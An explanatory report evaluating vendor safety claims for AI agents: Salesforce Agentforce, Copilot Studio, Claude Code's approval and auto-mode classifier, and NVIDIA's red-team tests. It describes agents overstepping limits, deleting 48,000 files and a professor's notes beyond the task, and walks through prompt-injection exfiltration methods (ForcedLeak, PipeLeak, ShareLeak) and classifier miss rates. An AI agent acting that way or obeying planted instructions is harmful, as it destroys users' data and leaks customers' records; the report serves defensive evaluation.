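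| Function | What it does | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Adds the company's own records to the prompt | The model invents an answer |
| Masking | Replaces personal data with placeholders before the text reaches the model | The model's provider sees names and card numbers |
| Zero data retention | Binds outside model providers by contract not to keep the data | Customer data stays on another company's servers |
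| Toxicity detection | Scans text for harmful language | The agent insults or upsets someone |
| Audit trail | Records each step a prompt goes through | Nobody can work out afterwards what happened |

"Zero retention" is a slightly too strong description of the agreements. According to Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Notices and License Information* (2026), the model providers scan inputs and outputs for breaches of their usage policies and have agreed not to "otherwise retain or use" the data. That wording may let them keep any data needed for the scan.

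Most of these protections made sense for the software Salesforce described in *Inside the Einstein Trust Layer* (2023). That software wrote text for emails and database fields. An employee could read a draft before using it, so the obvious worry was what an outside model provider might do with the data. An agent can also act on what the model writes, but the list of protections includes no check on where an action sends data.

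### Masking is off for agents

The Trailhead unit lists masking among the Trust Layer's protections, but in May 2026 it also included the sentence "Data masking for LLMs is currently disabled for agents." Masking remains available for features that draft service replies or summarise work, but the refund agent would send customers' real names and addresses to the model. The retention agreement would then be the main protection against misuse by the model provider.

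The developer guide lists masking without this exception, even though it is a guide to Agentforce. Two other sources also omit the exception. heise online's *Salesforce*, an article about the company's agents, describes the Trust Layer replacing personal information with placeholders before a prompt goes to an outside model. An OECD catalogue of AI tools lists masking as one of the Trust Layer's protections. A buyer who checked Salesforce's claim against either source would become more confident in it, although it isn't true of agents.

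Salesforce gives no reason for turning masking off. A likely reason is that agents need the real data. For example, a refund agent can't look up an order if masking has replaced the customer's email address with a placeholder.

### How ForcedLeak worked

In September 2025 Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack that could make Agentforce send customer records to an attacker. The attack used Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that puts a form on a company's website and saves the answers in the CRM as sales leads. The attacker wrote instructions for the agent in a free-text field on the form.

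The attacker's text had no effect until an employee asked the agent an ordinary question about the new lead. The agent then read the text and treated it as part of its task. It looked up sensitive details of other leads and put them in the web address of an image. When the system loaded the image, it sent the details to the server at that address.

Salesforce had a list of trusted outside addresses that should have prevented this. But one domain on the list had expired, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that anyone could buy it for as little as $5. An administrator who had followed all of Salesforce's advice would have had little reason to suspect that the list was out of date.

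Noma rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, according to Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025). Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* says the score was 9.1 at first. Noma had an interest in a high score. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that the company had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform. The mechanism is better supported than the score, because Salesforce acknowledged the report and changed its product. These articles describe a demonstration by researchers and report no theft from a real company.

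### One record on its way in and out

Suppose the boot shop uses Agentforce and has a customer called Marta, whose record holds her email address and orders. An employee asks the agent to summarise the new enquiries, one of which contains hidden instructions.

Most of the protections Salesforce describes apply to Marta's record on its way to the model. The agent fetches the record through Salesforce's retrieval system and adds it to the prompt. The model provider processes the prompt and, under its agreement with Salesforce, doesn't keep it. The toxicity check finds nothing offensive in the reply. The audit trail records each step.

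The reply also contains an image address with Marta's email address inside it. When the employee's screen loads the image, the email address goes to the owner of the image's server, who isn't a model provider and has no agreement with Salesforce. The toxicity check wouldn't flag the image address, because it isn't toxic. The audit trail doesn't stop the leak, though it might later help the shop find out whose details it lost.

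Masking might not have helped even if it had been on. Salesforce's *Explore LLM Data Masking* explains that the Trust Layer puts the original data back after the model replies. The model would have written a placeholder in the image address, and the Trust Layer could then have replaced the placeholder with Marta's real address. Salesforce hasn't described the process in enough detail to tell whether this would happen. The possibility is still a reason to doubt the advice in PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk* to use masking as a defence against prompt injection.

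*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot and the general pattern behind it. A system is open to this kind of theft whenever it combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and a retention agreement does not remove any part of it.

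### A fix for web addresses, then a leak by email

Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. By 8 September, Salesforce had regained control of the expired domain and begun enforcing a list of Trusted URLs, which stopped agents from sending output to URLs that weren't on it. Noma published its findings on 25 September. A Salesforce spokesperson told Hackread that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area" and that the company was continuing to invest in security controls.

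This was a good fix because it blocks the route for stealing data without needing to recognise the attack. In an alert to customers, quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce described the list as protection "after a successful prompt injection". That is much franker than telling customers not to worry about where their data might go.

The fix also meant that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. PromptArmor advises them to avoid broad entries that cover sites where anyone can post, and to block images unless the agent needs them. This is easy to get wrong. Salesforce's newer Agentforce Coworker hides web addresses by default, but its instructions, *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, use Google Docs as the example of an address to trust,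 even though anyone can create a document there.

In April 2026 Capsule Security published a second attack on Agentforce, called PipeLeak. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that the instructions again arrived through a public lead form, but the agent returned the data by email. A list of trusted web addresses does not restrict an email tool. According to Claw Times, which cites VentureBeat, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required a person to confirm email actions by default. The new default should protect more customers than fixing one scenario, provided the person reads the email before confirming.

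### Salesforce's advice to administrators

Salesforce now gives administrators sensible security advice, most of it presented as shared responsibility. *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* makes Salesforce responsible for the platform, the built-in guardrails and a set of ready-made actions. Administrators are responsible for the data the agent can reach, the agent's design and the checks on users' identity. The guide advises them to apply least privilege, verify users before private actions and validate all user input.

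Validating input is the hardest of these for someone who doesn't write code. A form can reject a phone number with letters in it, but it can't easily reject a complaint that contains an instruction, because the complaint and the instruction are both ordinary sentences. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Prompts*, written for developers, says that methods for reducing prompt injection are still evolving and that one method may not be enough.

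Limiting permissions is more reliable. Salesforce's *Why Secure AI Starts With You* says that every agent runs as a Salesforce user, whose permissions the administrator should restrict tightly. If the agent in ForcedLeak had been able to read only the lead the employee asked about, the attacker would have got little more than the text submitted on the form. That restriction would have made the agent less useful, since a sales team may well want to compare leads.

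Salesforce's *Best Practices for Secure Agentforce Implementation* comes closest to explaining the problem when it warns that badly scoped actions "can bypass protections established at the data or channel level". But it also counts "natural-language instructions" as guardrails, along with the Trust Layer and a second model that monitors the agent. By that definition, the instruction "never share customer data" is a guardrail, although nothing enforces it.

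### Salesforce records in a Microsoft agent

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which also requires no code, had a similar leak of Salesforce records. The security company Zenity copied the design of one of the platform's best-known examples, a customer-service agent built by the consulting firm McKinsey. Zenity connected its copy to a Salesforce test environment and sent the agent an email containing a prompt injection. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, the agent replied with complete CRM records without anyone approving the reply.

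Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) found the result sobering, although its author is generally suspicious of overhyped security reports. According to Zenity's account on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months. Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter that recognised the malicious messages Zenity had sent. If so, it was narrower than Salesforce's Trusted URLs, because an attacker could try different wording.

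Capsule Security also published an attack called ShareLeak alongside PipeLeak. It put instructions in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and made a Copilot Studio agent email customer data to the attacker. Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026. It had a severity score of 7.5, compared with Noma's 9.4 for a similar leak.

Claw Times says Microsoft's patch didn't fully prevent the leak, while Security Boulevard reports only that Microsoft patched the flaw. The discrepancy may come from Microsoft's older defences. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* says independent research found that these defences detected outgoing data but did not block it. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) classifies the two attacks as an incident with actual harm, though Security Boulevard describes what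 attackers could have done.

Microsoft lets an agent's maker decide several things, including whether to add the payment approval steps recommended in the unofficial copy of its application card. Adversa AI adds that, by default, autonomous agents act without approval for each action. It tells operators to require a login on every channel and to set rules on which connected services may exchange data. These tasks are demanding for the business staff the product is meant to attract. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) demonstrates what can happen when nobody limits the agent's actions either. A simple prompt injection made its travel-booking agent leak card details and book a trip for $0.

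### Who pays when an agent errs

Salesforce's contract terms are much less reassuring than its product pages. In the notices that cover Agentforce, Salesforce warns that a model's output may be inaccurate or harmful, and states that "Customer assumes all responsibility for such output", including its safety. Its acceptable use policy for AI (Salesforce, 2025) also makes customers responsible for determining whether their use of the technology is safe. If the refund agent pays the wrong person because the model misread a complaint, the shop would normally bear the loss.

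In its *Main Services Agreement*, last updated in June 2026, Salesforce warrants that its documentation will accurately describe the safeguards for customer data and that its services will work materially as documented. A Salesforce list of AI resources classes the Trust Layer help page as documentation, so a false statement there could breach the warranty. The same list puts a Trailhead course under "Informational Resources", which suggests that reassurances in Trailhead units carry less legal weight. The agreement also replaces any earlier "proposals or representations", so a salesperson's promise has little force unless it appears in the order form.

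The remedy for a breach of warranty is to end the contract and get back the prepaid fees for the remaining months. The customer must first give notice, and Salesforce then has 30 days to fix the breach. Salesforce took 42 days to fix ForcedLeak, but customers probably could not have ended their contracts over it, because they learned of it 17 days after the fix.

Suppose the shop prepays €12,000 a year and a leak occurs with four months left. The shop spends €40,000 on lawyers and notifying customers, and loses €20,000 in profit from customers who leave.

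- For a breach of warranty, the shop could recover €4,000, which is the unused part of its fee.
- For a breach of another duty, such as maintaining appropriate safeguards, it could recover at most €12,000, because the agreement caps liability at twelve months' fees. It could recover none of the lost profit.

The shop would therefore bear at least €48,000 of the €60,000. It might also struggle to prove that Salesforce breached the agreement. Salesforce's duty to prevent disclosure excludes disclosure by the customer or its users, and in ForcedLeak an employee's question set off the leak. The agreement defines a user as an individual, but Salesforce tells administrators that every agent runs as a user, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion covers a leak by an agent.

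If Marta sued the shop, Salesforce would have no contractual duty to defend the shop, because it covers its customers only against intellectual property claims. Salesforce also disclaims responsibility for leaks through outside applications that a customer connects, which would probably include an agent like Zenity's.

Terms like these are common in business software, and the liability cap protects both sides. Salesforce also can't know how each customer will set up an agent, but only Salesforce could have kept an expired domain off its own list.

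The order form takes precedence over the standard agreement, so a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms there. A boot shop probably can't, and would do better to build an agent that can open only one customer's record at a time and can send email only to the address in that record.

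## A human-approval claim: Anthropic's Claude Code

Salesforce's email confirmations work only if people read them. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people handle such requests, because its coding agent, Claude Code, originally relied on human approval for most risky actions.

### What Claude Code asks about

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's own computer. Suppose the shop's developer asks it to tidy up the refund agent's code. Claude Code reads the files without asking permission. Before it changes a file or runs a command, it shows the developer the proposed action and waits. The developer can accept, refuse, or accept and tell it not to ask again about that kind of command.

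Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls human approval "a safe default", and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says it "keeps users safe". Both add that it interrupts users frequently. The safety claim depends on users reading each request and being able to recognise a harmful one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) argues that the average user can recognise a harmful request, because that user is a developer who knows what a delete command does.

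Users can change how often Claude Code asks by choosing a *permission mode*. The manual page Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six.

| Mode | What runs without a request to the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and running read-only commands |
| Accept edits | Also editing, moving and deleting files inside the working folder |
| Plan | Research, but normally no edits until the user approves a plan |
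| Auto | Most actions, after a second model has checked the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Read-only actions and whatever the user allowed in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

The name "accept edits" is a little misleading, because the mode also lets Claude Code run `rm`, the standard command for deleting files. The manual states this plainly, but a developer who turns the mode on to avoid approving small corrections might not expect it to cover deletion.

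### How attention wears off

Most of a coding agent's requests are harmless, and the dangerous ones appear in the same kind of box. If one command in 500 is dangerous, a developer who accepts everything unread makes the right choice 499 times and saves time on each one. Anthropic calls the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue."

In Anthropic's earlier usage data, users accepted about 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. This doesn't prove that users weren't reading the requests, since nearly all the commands may have deserved approval. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although people also reject plans simply because they are bad.

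Many users found ways to avoid the requests. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they interrupted the agent more often while it worked.

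Anthropic also directly tested whether people pay attention to approval requests. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

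The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in a post explaining why an automatic check would replace most human approvals. The post reports tests by two outside firms, but these examined the automatic check and the models, not people's attention. There seems to be no independent study of how often people catch an agent's errors at the approval prompt. The 13.6% is therefore a rough figure, though the gap to be explained is large.

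### A sandbox, then an automatic check

Anthropic's first response was a sandbox for the commands Claude Code runs. Commands in the sandbox can read files, but can write only inside the working folder and have no network access by default. Because the operating system enforces these limits, Claude Code can run most commands without asking for approval. This cut approval requests by 84%, according to Anthropic, and the remaining ones are more likely to matter.

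The sandbox takes some work to set up and maintain, since a developer has to configure each new capability a task needs. It also doesn't protect files inside the working folder, where Claude Code needs to write.

The second response was *auto mode*, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) makes most of the approval decisions for the user. An action goes through several steps.

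1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. It sets aside very broad permissions, which would let commands skip the check.
2. It allows read-only actions and most file edits in the working folder without consulting the classifier.
3. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision on most other actions, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier reconsiders it with more careful reasoning.
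5. If the classifier still blocks the action, Claude Code looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps instructions planted in a file from reaching it. But the classifier also lacks information that could reveal a mistake, such as where a folder actually leads.

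On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In current versions it is the default on every plan for ordinary sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Most users now have to opt in to human approval of each action, which was once the "safe default".

### How many harmful actions get through

Anthropic tested the first version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

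At those rates, the classifier would let through about 17 of every 100 harmful actions of this kind and wrongly block about 40 of every 10,000 ordinary actions.

With a sample of only 52, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share that pass runs from about 9% to 30%. The classifier has also changed since then and now runs on a newer model by default.

Anthropic accepted part of the 17% miss rate in exchange for fewer false alarms. The quick first check alone missed 6.6% of the harmful actions, but it would have blocked 850 of the 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding the careful second check reduced that number to 40 and also let more harmful actions through. Anthropic could have made auto mode stricter, but developers who kept getting false alarms might well have gone back to bypass mode.

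Miss rates differ a great deal between tests, because the actions differ.

| Harmful actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of the agent overstepping | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to steal data | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Invented attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the classifier | 7% |

The third row allows the fairest comparison with the human testers, who missed 86% of the same commands. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding an inattentive person to the automatic check would therefore have helped very little.

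Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 prompt-injection attempts in auto mode, and all failed. But the models themselves accounted for nearly all of this resistance, since only 0.09% of attempts had succeeded against the latest Claude models in bypass mode.

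When the classifier missed one of the 52 actions, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude Code to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) may not mean to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. In its August post, it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

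### Why Anthropic also limits the environment

Anthropic advises developers to limit what an agent can reach before they try to influence how it behaves. Training and classifiers make harmful actions less likely, but some will always get through. A limit in the environment doesn't depend on anyone recognising an action as harmful. If a password never enters the sandbox, for example, the agent can't leak it from there, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the agent's own mistake.

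In a February 2026 exercise, one of Anthropic's researchers tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. The prompt included a step to read the colleague's AWS keys and send them to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the user had supplied the instructions, the model-based defences had no mismatch between the request and the action to detect. Blocking the outgoing connection, or keeping the keys where Claude Code couldn't read them, would have stopped the leak.

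Limits also fail if they are too loose. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. A hostile file made the agent upload other files to the attacker's account on that service. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting requests to its service that didn't carry the session's own credential. AgentCore has a similar weakness, because code in its sandbox can send data to an outsider's S3 storage.

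Cowork has stronger isolation than Claude Code partly because its users are less likely to understand commands well enough to judge an approval request.

Anthropic describes three problems that it is still working on.

- *Poisoned memory.* Agents keep more and more notes between sessions. A planted instruction in those notes returns each time the agent starts.
- *Trust between agents.* One agent may treat another's report as more reliable than a web page, even if the report repeats an instruction from a web page.
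- *Identity.* It isn't settled whether an agent should have its own account and permissions or use those of the person it works for.

### The deletion of 48,000 files in September 2026

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the deletion.

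InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer was repairing software that analyses stock options and had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten repair tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called the mirror.

*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of what went wrong. An existing script couldn't update the mirror, so Claude Code wrote its own script to clear the old one. The mirror contained 614 Windows *junctions*, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them and emptied the real folders. It deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

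Neither Antipov nor InternetUA states the permission mode or says whether the developer approved the script. Auto mode had been the default on several plans for about a month, but the developer could have chosen another mode or used an older version. The developer had clearly approved a rebuild of the mirror that left the originals untouched.

Manual approval might not have prevented the loss. The developer would have needed to notice the junctions and work out how the script would treat them, and even a careful reader could have missed this. The classifier would have had a similar problem, because it receives no tool results and the user had asked for the mirror to be rebuilt. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an added Linux system.

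The script also damaged the project's local Git history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted having no current copy in a remote repository. Reddit users suggested trying file-recovery software and Windows' saved copies, but neither account reports that the developer recovered the files.

### A law professor's course files in November 2026

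William Baude, a constitutional law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in his old lecture notes. Claude deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) dates the deletion to 4 November. Baude discovered it when he came back from lunch, according to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026).

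It isn't clear which of Anthropic's apps Baude was using, or in which mode. Anthropic had said on 22 October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, so a new session might have started in that mode. If the deletion happened during lunch, nobody was there to answer an approval request, so either Baude had given a broad approval earlier or the mode didn't require one. He had asked for new page numbers, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that he agreed to delete anything.

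Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Dropbox keeps earlier versions of files on its own servers, where Claude couldn't delete them. The September developer's version history was on the same disk as the files, so the same script could destroy both.

Cowork has a setting that lets the agent read and change files in a folder but not delete them, which would have suited Baude's task. But a user would think to choose it only if they expected a deletion. Tom's Hardware reports two more such losses in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* and *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

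### Frank warnings that users may not meet

Anthropic has been much more open about its automatic check than AWS was about its filter for prompt attacks. It published a 17% miss rate, which it called "the honest number", and explained why the misses happen. The manual says auto mode "does not guarantee safety". A deployer who read all this would have a realistic idea of what the check can do.

Many users probably haven't read the miss rate, which is in an engineering article, or the warning, which is far down a very long manual page. Claude Code shows a notice with a link to that page the first time auto mode starts by default. That is a reasonable way to inform a professional developer, but less reasonable for someone who wants page numbers changed before the next lecture.

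Even a reader of the manual could be unsure whether auto mode protects existing files. The actions blocked by default include irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but those allowed by default include "Local file operations in your working directory". Deleting old lecture notes from that folder could seem to belong on either list.

The September developer's instruction to leave the originals alone also gave limited protection. The classifier treats such an instruction as a reason to block an action, but Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. For "a hard guarantee", the manual recommends a *deny rule*, which blocks a specified action in every mode. But a rule against delete commands might not have blocked a script that deleted files another way.

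Before starting the task, the shop's developer can prepare for a bad approval by pushing the current code to a remote repository that Claude Code can't change, then giving Claude Code a separate copy in a container with no links to the original. The developer can let routine commands run there and save close review for the plan and the finished changes.

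## A testing claim: NVIDIA's safety tests of a research agent

An approval request gives a person a last chance to stop a bad action. Testing should reveal the problem earlier, before the agent handles real data. But vendors use "tested" to describe several different activities, and passing means something different for each.

### Scripts, simulated customers and attack suites

In a *scripted evaluation*, a developer writes the customer's messages in advance and compares the agent's behaviour with an expected result. A *simulated user* is a second model that writes the customer's messages as the conversation unfolds. An *automated attack suite* sends the agent hostile messages and counts how many succeed.

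AWS offers tools for the first two. Its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that tests agents on demand and can score a sample of their live conversations. According to AWS's *Evaluate agent performance with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations*, the service "ensures your agents meet quality standards before and after deployment". "Ensures" is too strong, because the service produces scores from a model acting as judge, and the deployer still has to choose the standard and fix an agent that falls short of it.

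Whether an agent passes a test can also depend on a setting that the buyer never sees. *I tried the batch evaluation (Preview) of AgentCore Evaluations*, a third-party walkthrough from Classmethod, explains how AWS compares an agent's tool calls with an expected sequence. Suppose the shop expects its agent to look up the order, check the policy and then issue the refund. One setting accepts the expected tools in any order, so an agent that issued the refund before checking the policy would pass. Another requires the right order but allows other calls in between, so an agent that emailed the order to a stranger before issuing the refund would also pass. Both settings can be useful, because an agent may reasonably make an extra lookup.

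To simulate a user, the developer gives the second model a profile and a goal, and that model talks to the agent until it reaches the goal or runs out of turns. AWS's *User simulation* says the changing phrasing exposes cases that hand-written scripts miss. That is plausible, since real customers word complaints in ways developers wouldn't think of. But the simulated customer only pursues goals the developer thought of, so a developer who never invents a dishonest customer won't find out how the agent treats one.

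Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* is an attack suite that reports an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that worked. Microsoft (2025) extended the suite to agents in a public preview, with more than twenty attack strategies, and described it as "ensuring strong safeguards" as agents go into production. A low rate shows that most of these particular attacks failed. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, reviewers tried PyRIT, the toolkit underneath the suite. They praised its automation and multi-turn attacks but found it limited at tracking an agent's state and analysing its behaviour over long periods. Such a test could easily miss an instruction that stays in the agent's notes until the following week.

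With all of these tools, the deployer does the testing. NVIDIA tested one of its own agents and published the results, which few vendors do.

### The research agent and the planted attacks

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests that researchers at NVIDIA and Lakera, an AI security company, ran on NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant. A user uploads documents and asks a question, and AI-Q turns the question into search queries, searches the documents and the web, summarises what it finds, runs more searches to improve the summary, and formats the final report. The steps always run in the same order and the tools can only search, whereas the refund agent chooses its own tools, one of which pays people.

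If a tester hides a hostile document in the agent's library and the attack fails, the failure doesn't show whether the summarising model resisted the instruction or the search never found the document. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by intercepting the text that passes between steps. An *injection probe* adds hostile text to the search results, as if the search had found it. *Evaluation probes* then check the output of three later steps, which shows where an attack weakens or strengthens. For the refund agent, a tester could add an instruction to an order note just after the agent fetches it, then check the agent's plan, refund call and reply.

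The researchers wrote 22 attack scenarios. In eight of them the user was the attacker, for example someone who wanted information on making methamphetamine or the phone numbers of Amazon employees. In the other fourteen an innocent user asked for a report on cystic fibrosis or Amazon's finances, and the attack came through the search results. Each scenario had 21 attacks, and the researchers ran each attack five times because the agent's behavior varies, for a total of 2,310 runs. People wrote the first attacks, and Lakera's software produced variants adapted to each scenario. This is a harder test than a fixed list of known attacks, but outsiders can't repeat it exactly because the software is proprietary.

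Every measurement was a risk score from 0 to 1. In most scenarios, GPT-4.1 was the judge and could give only 0, 0.5 or 1. To check the judge, the researchers had people score 99 final reports. The judge gave the same score as the people in 76.8% of cases and was within 0.5 of their score in 98%. The judge's average score was 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the people, so the published risks may be slightly too low.

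### Results before and after defences

Attacks hidden in search results weakened as they passed through the agent. Their average risk score was 0.38 after the first summary and 0.17 in the final report. The paper describes the two later steps as reducing risk by 68% and 65%, but the averages fit only if those are the shares of risk that remained after each step (0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 ≈ 0.17). Attacks by the user did not weaken. Their average score was 0.42 at the start and 0.44 at the end.

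The averages make the agent look safer than it was, because at least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. One successful attack made the agent write an image link containing the user's email address. ForcedLeak used the same method to take customer records out of Salesforce.

Ghosh and colleagues then tried two sets of defences. For the first, they added an instruction to the final step's prompt, telling the model to leave out links and text unrelated to the topic. They tested it on a few scenarios in which planted text had regularly got into the report. Risk fell by about half on average, but at least one attack still succeeded completely in every scenario. They conclude that defences in the prompt are not enough alone.

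The second set combined prompt rules with a guard model, a small model that screens text for harmful content. The researchers hid 2,200 harmful requests inside scientific questions, 200 for each of eleven subjects such as harassment and illegal weapons. With these defences, the attack success rate fell from 24.0% to 3.7%, or from 528 requests to about 81. This is a large improvement, but the attacker was always the user, so the experiment doesn't show that the same defences would stop an instruction planted in a document, which is the bigger worry for an agent that reads order notes. The result also depends partly on the judge, since the guard model counted 21% of attacks as successful instead of 24% when the researchers used it as the judge.

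NVIDIA released records of 10,796 runs, some with defences and some without. Some of the runs used harmless requests for comparison. Each record contains the inputs, the outputs and the steps in between, so a buyer's security team can open a failed case, see what the agent did, and check whether the judge scored it correctly.

### What the evidence establishes

The results give a buyer good reason to believe that this agent was easy to mislead and that some defences helped. The first finding is more credible because NVIDIA had little to gain from publishing it about its own product.

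The evidence covers one configuration, with a particular NVIDIA model, a fixed sequence of steps and tools that can only search. It doesn't show how often a real attack would succeed, because the injection probes skipped the search and an attacker's document might never turn up in the results. Ghosh and colleagues also say they did not test tool misuse, manipulation over a long conversation or ordinary accidents, which are three of the main ways a refund agent could lose money. They also didn't measure whether the first defence made the reports worse. A rule against unrelated links might remove some useful references too.

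### When the deployer changes something

NVIDIA publishes AI-Q as a blueprint for others to build on, so a deployer will probably change it. Any of the usual changes can make NVIDIA's earlier safety test results unreliable.

- *The model.* A Microsoft developer ran the same attacks on the same application with three older models. The success rate was 0% with GPT-4o mini, 2% with Llama 3.1 and 12.5% with Hermes 3. Microsoft's cloud had also added a content filter to the first model, so the 0% describes the model and the filter together.
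- *The prompt.* Extra instructions in one prompt roughly halved the risk in NVIDIA's test. Someone who later shortened that prompt to save money could undo the improvement without noticing.
- *The data.* The cystic fibrosis test used 43 medical papers. A shop's agent reads complaints, and anyone can write one.
- *The tools.* Like a report on a model alone, NVIDIA's results don't show what a planted instruction could do with a payment tool.

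A model can also change without any action by the deployer. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the invented example of a home assistant that turns on the lights when its user says it is too dark to read. After a silent update to the model, the assistant sometimes asks whether the user would like a lamp on. Neither response would fail an ordinary test, but the product has become more annoying. After a similar change, a refund agent could pay without first asking for a photo of the broken zip.

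AWS's advice to rerun attack tests after every change is sound, but the attacks need updating too. Ghosh and colleagues point out that changing the model can make an existing attack useless. If the shop changes models and reruns its old attacks, its score may improve only because those attacks were written for the old model.

### Ninety per cent, eight times in a row

Suppose the refund agent handles 90% of requests correctly and each request is independent. A salesperson who showed the shop eight refunds would then have about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of showing no mistakes.

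Small tests have the same weakness. If an agent passes all five runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, because an agent with that rate would pass all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A hundred clean runs lower that limit to about 3%, and three hundred lower it to about 1%.

These calculations assume that failures are random, which they may not be. An agent that always fails on one of ten kinds of request and always succeeds on the rest might have the same average score as an agent that occasionally fails on all ten.

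| | Always fails one task in ten | Fails every task 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved eight times out of eight | 90% | 43% |
| Consistency score | 1 | 0.64 |

The consistency score comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent solves a given task, the score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task's score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds in half its runs. The shop would do much better with the first agent in the table, because testing could identify the kind of request it fails on, and the shop could send those customers to staff. Testing the second agent would show how often it fails, but not which requests it will fail on.

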